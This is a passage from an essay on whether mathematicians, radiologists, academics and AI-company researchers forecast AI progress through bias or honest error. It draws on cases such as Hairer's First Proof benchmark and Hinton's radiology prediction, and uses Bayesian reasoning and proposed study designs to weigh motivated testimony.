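Sceptical participants pointed out that companies also have a financial reason to exaggerate, because they answer to investors. A startup founder said that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, which depends on managing investors' expectations. However, the company researchers mostly described automated research as a serious danger. This makes it less convincing that they were simply promoting a product, but it doesn't rule out a financial motive, because a warning can also impress investors with how powerful the product is.

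Academic culture, by contrast, encourages scepticism. AI has a long history of unfulfilled promises, and reviewers reward criticism. One professor said that in universities "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject of an intelligence explosion risk being mocked as crackpots, and a company scientist thought academics feared losing funding. These academics may have a stake in appearing sceptical, but that stake is their current reputation rather than a fear that a machine will replace them.

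Fear of displacement doesn't explain the pattern well. Company researchers would be the first to lose their jobs to automated AI research, yet they see the clearest path to it. They are also well paid to work on it, so the two motives may partly cancel out. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the pattern either. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that AI companies there want to make money from applications and don't think much about an intelligence explosion. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a company can profit from AI without believing in the singularity.

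### Experts who reassured their colleagues

Events in 2026 tested several confident forecasts about AI in mathematics. In August 2025 Manjul Bhargava, a Fields medallist at Princeton, told Mint that AI would need "years" to develop the creativity required for mathematical breakthroughs and was "not really close yet". He expected it to spend the next two or three years learning to imitate solutions in undergraduate textbooks. He also said that mathematicians were not afraid but mostly excited, and that AI's answers to harder questions amused them.

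AI disproved the unit distance conjecture nine months later. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the turning point to around mid-May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) recounts that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November.

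In The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (February 2026), Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, described his reply to a high school student who worried that AI would make mathematicians useless. He told the student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. He already held this view in 2025, when he told Nazarbayev University's *Martin Hairer at ISAAC 2025* that AI does not create knowledge, so he didn't adopt it in response to a sudden threat.

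Hairer had also tested it. He and several colleagues had just released First Proof, a set of questions from their own unpublished research, with the answers encrypted online so that no AI system could find them. They left out questions that needed pictures or very long answers because these would have been unfair to the systems. In preliminary trials, the best public systems struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt. The systems sometimes impressed Hairer, but he found them vague about the crucial step.

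The First Proof team had a stake in the result, because they hoped the project would counter hype that was scaring away students and might deter funders. But the test's design left little room for that stake to affect the outcome, since anyone could put the questions to a model and compare its answers with the encrypted ones once the team released them. The trials seem to have given an accurate picture of AI in February, but it was a mistake to infer from it that the profession was safe.

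Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who apparently received the same letter, was more careful in his Computational Complexity blog post about it, *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026). He did not disagree with Hairer but warned that the state of the art "can quickly change". He noted that a few months earlier he would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem. He still guessed that the changes would come "slower rather than faster". The student, whose whole career was at stake, gave a better forecast than either professor.

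Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Understanding AI that mathematicians often comment on what AI can do now without trying to work out where its abilities are heading, a temptation he thinks many people share. This explanation doesn't involve anyone's job, and is close to Turing's point about people who judge all machines by the ones they have seen.

Mathematicians with the same stake have also made very different forecasts. In 2000 Alain Connes, quoted in Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, said that the Millennium Prize problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Timothy Gowers predicted, the same year, a short golden age in which computers would do the boring parts, and then, within a century, computers so good at proving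 theorems that they would completely change pure mathematics. Twice, a model has solved on its first attempt a problem Gowers had worked on for some time, which he found "not particularly pleasant".

### Believers who were early

People who expected machines to surpass us have made equally large mistakes. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. A forecast of just over 50% can be reasonable and still fail, but Good was also confident enough to claim that humanity's survival depended on such a machine.

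Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the first date, and the second is still more than three years away. He mentioned the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and gave exact dates so that nobody could keep postponing the predicted arrival.

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known failed prediction, which was about radiologists. In 2016 Hinton, who later co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion, compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. Inside Story quotes him as saying that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

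Ten years later, radiologists are in demand. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% after 2016, to 400. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, American government statisticians expect employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, puts radiologists' average salary in 2025 at $571,000.

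Hinton explained his mistake in a June 2026 interview, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes at length. He had overlooked how many more scans hospitals would order if reading them became cheaper. For example, if AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans, and the number of scans triples, hospitals need 50% more radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Hinton thinks machines are now taking over that part of the job, and calls his forecast "way early" rather than simply false.

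Hinton's explanation is ignorance of other people's work, not profit. His mistake also shows why the record of displacement forecasts is weak evidence about the singularity. Machines can become very good at a profession's main task while the profession grows, and that growth doesn't show whether machines will learn to do AI research.

Townhall, a conservative American outlet, uses Hinton's mistake to argue against regulating AI. That gives it a motive for publicising the mistake, but Hinton still made it.

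These cases also can't show which side is wrong more often, because people remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or made by someone famous, and journalists choose whom to ask. For instance, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalls in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that, about a year and a half earlier, 80% of the mathematicians in one conference room thought larger language models could never solve open research problems. If he remembers correctly, most of them were wrong, but he has an interest in the story and nobody seems to have recorded their names.

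### Why a motive does not make a belief false

A belief can be both convenient and true. A mathematician who hopes that AI will stall may be right that it will, and a company that profits from rapid progress may be making rapid progress. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

A motive does affect how much we learn from someone's opinion. Suppose an expert says that machines will not replace the profession soon. By the usual rule for updating on evidence,

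odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of the expert saying it if true) / (chance of the expert saying it if false)

In this example, a claim about the singularity starts with a 50% chance of being true. If a disinterested expert would make the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4, and hearing the expert make it raises the probability to 80%. If a threatened expert would make the claim 90% of the time in either case, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. The threatened expert's statement is not evidence for or against the claim, so lowering the probability because the expert has a motive would also be a mistake.

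Most people with a stake are somewhere in between. If a threatened expert would give the reassurance 90% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false, hearing it raises the probability that it is true only from 50% to 60%. The same expert's warning would be much stronger evidence. The expert would warn of replacement 10% of the time when the reassurance is true and 40% when it is false, so hearing the warning raises the probability of replacement from 50% to 80%. This is a reason to take Gowers seriously, since he predicted something he didn't want. For the same reason, an AI company's admission that its agents fail at most serving code deserves more weight than its announcement of a new record.

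A personal stake has no bearing on an argument that everyone can check. The estimate that r is about 1.39 for AI software is as good as its data, regardless of who wants it to be true. Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for something, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, is mathematically sound, but withheld the 1,147 pages while five physicists examined them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians thought such secrecy risked "creating an illusion of progress". Their suspicion was a good reason to want outside checks but not to conclude that the proof was wrong, and the physicists accepted it in November.

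Checks can also find that a result is correct but its paper is flawed. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that OpenAI's computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the one in its paper. Hansen thinks the computer code does solve the problem, but the commercial rush had made the paper confusing.

Checking individual claims is not quite enough, because a company can publish its successes and keep quiet about its failures. First Proof avoids this because people with no ties to AI companies choose its questions in advance. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, gives similar reasons for the independence of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, nine mathematicians who advise the AI companies without pay. He expects the companies to try to use whatever the group says for publicity.

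### Telling bias from honest error

We can't tell from Bhargava's reassurance or Hinton's warning whether fear, hope or plain misjudgement produced it. Critics can also accuse experts of bias whatever they believe, by saying that those who doubt the singularity are in denial and those who expect it have joined the industry or want attention. Since bias can be used to explain any opinion, the accusation doesn't help us identify which opinions are biased.

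People's responses to new evidence are more informative. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025, after AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too unreliable began to try them and found that they could help with new research. By September 2026 Hairer was calling it "obvious" that AI had had a profound impact on mathematical research, and he rejected the "ostrich" approach of refusing to talk to the companies. He didn't say in that post whether he still thought mathematicians were safe. But people who are avoiding the evidence don't usually announce that their field has changed, so honest error seems the likelier explanation in his case.

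A proper test would collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could give mathematicians and radiologists the same information about current AI systems, then ask them to estimate when AI will pass a set of tests in both fields. If each group predicted a later date for its own field than the other group did, that would suggest bias but not prove it, because each group also knows its own work better. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would separate the two explanations, since better knowledge should make people's forecasts about their own field more accurate, while a wish for their jobs to be safe should make those forecasts consistently too late.

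Researchers could also pay a randomly chosen half of the forecasters for accuracy. If the paid mathematicians expected AI to arrive sooner than the unpaid ones did, some of the unpaid group's optimism about their jobs was probably wishful thinking. If payment made no difference, they most likely believed what they said, though they could still be mistaken.

For the AI companies, the same approach would compare each person's views over time. The four former employees in Field and colleagues' study had mixed views, but nobody knows whether they became more sceptical after they left or left because they were sceptical. The next table shows what we would expect under each explanation for the difference between companies and universities.

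| Explanation | What a study should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| inside knowledge | company staff forecast more accurately, and academics change their minds when they get the same access |
| self-selection | new employees held their views before they joined |
| commercial incentive | staff who own more shares expect faster progress, and views cool after people sell or leave |
| academic norms | academics are less sceptical in anonymous answers than in public |

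More than one of these explanations could be true, and researchers would have to measure how much each contributes. They could not score forecasts of the singularity itself until it happened or the predicted dates passed, but they could score forecasts of nearer events, such as when AI agents will complete month-long research projects without help. If someone consistently predicted that those events would come later than they did, and the later dates suited them, others would have good reason to discount their next reassurance.
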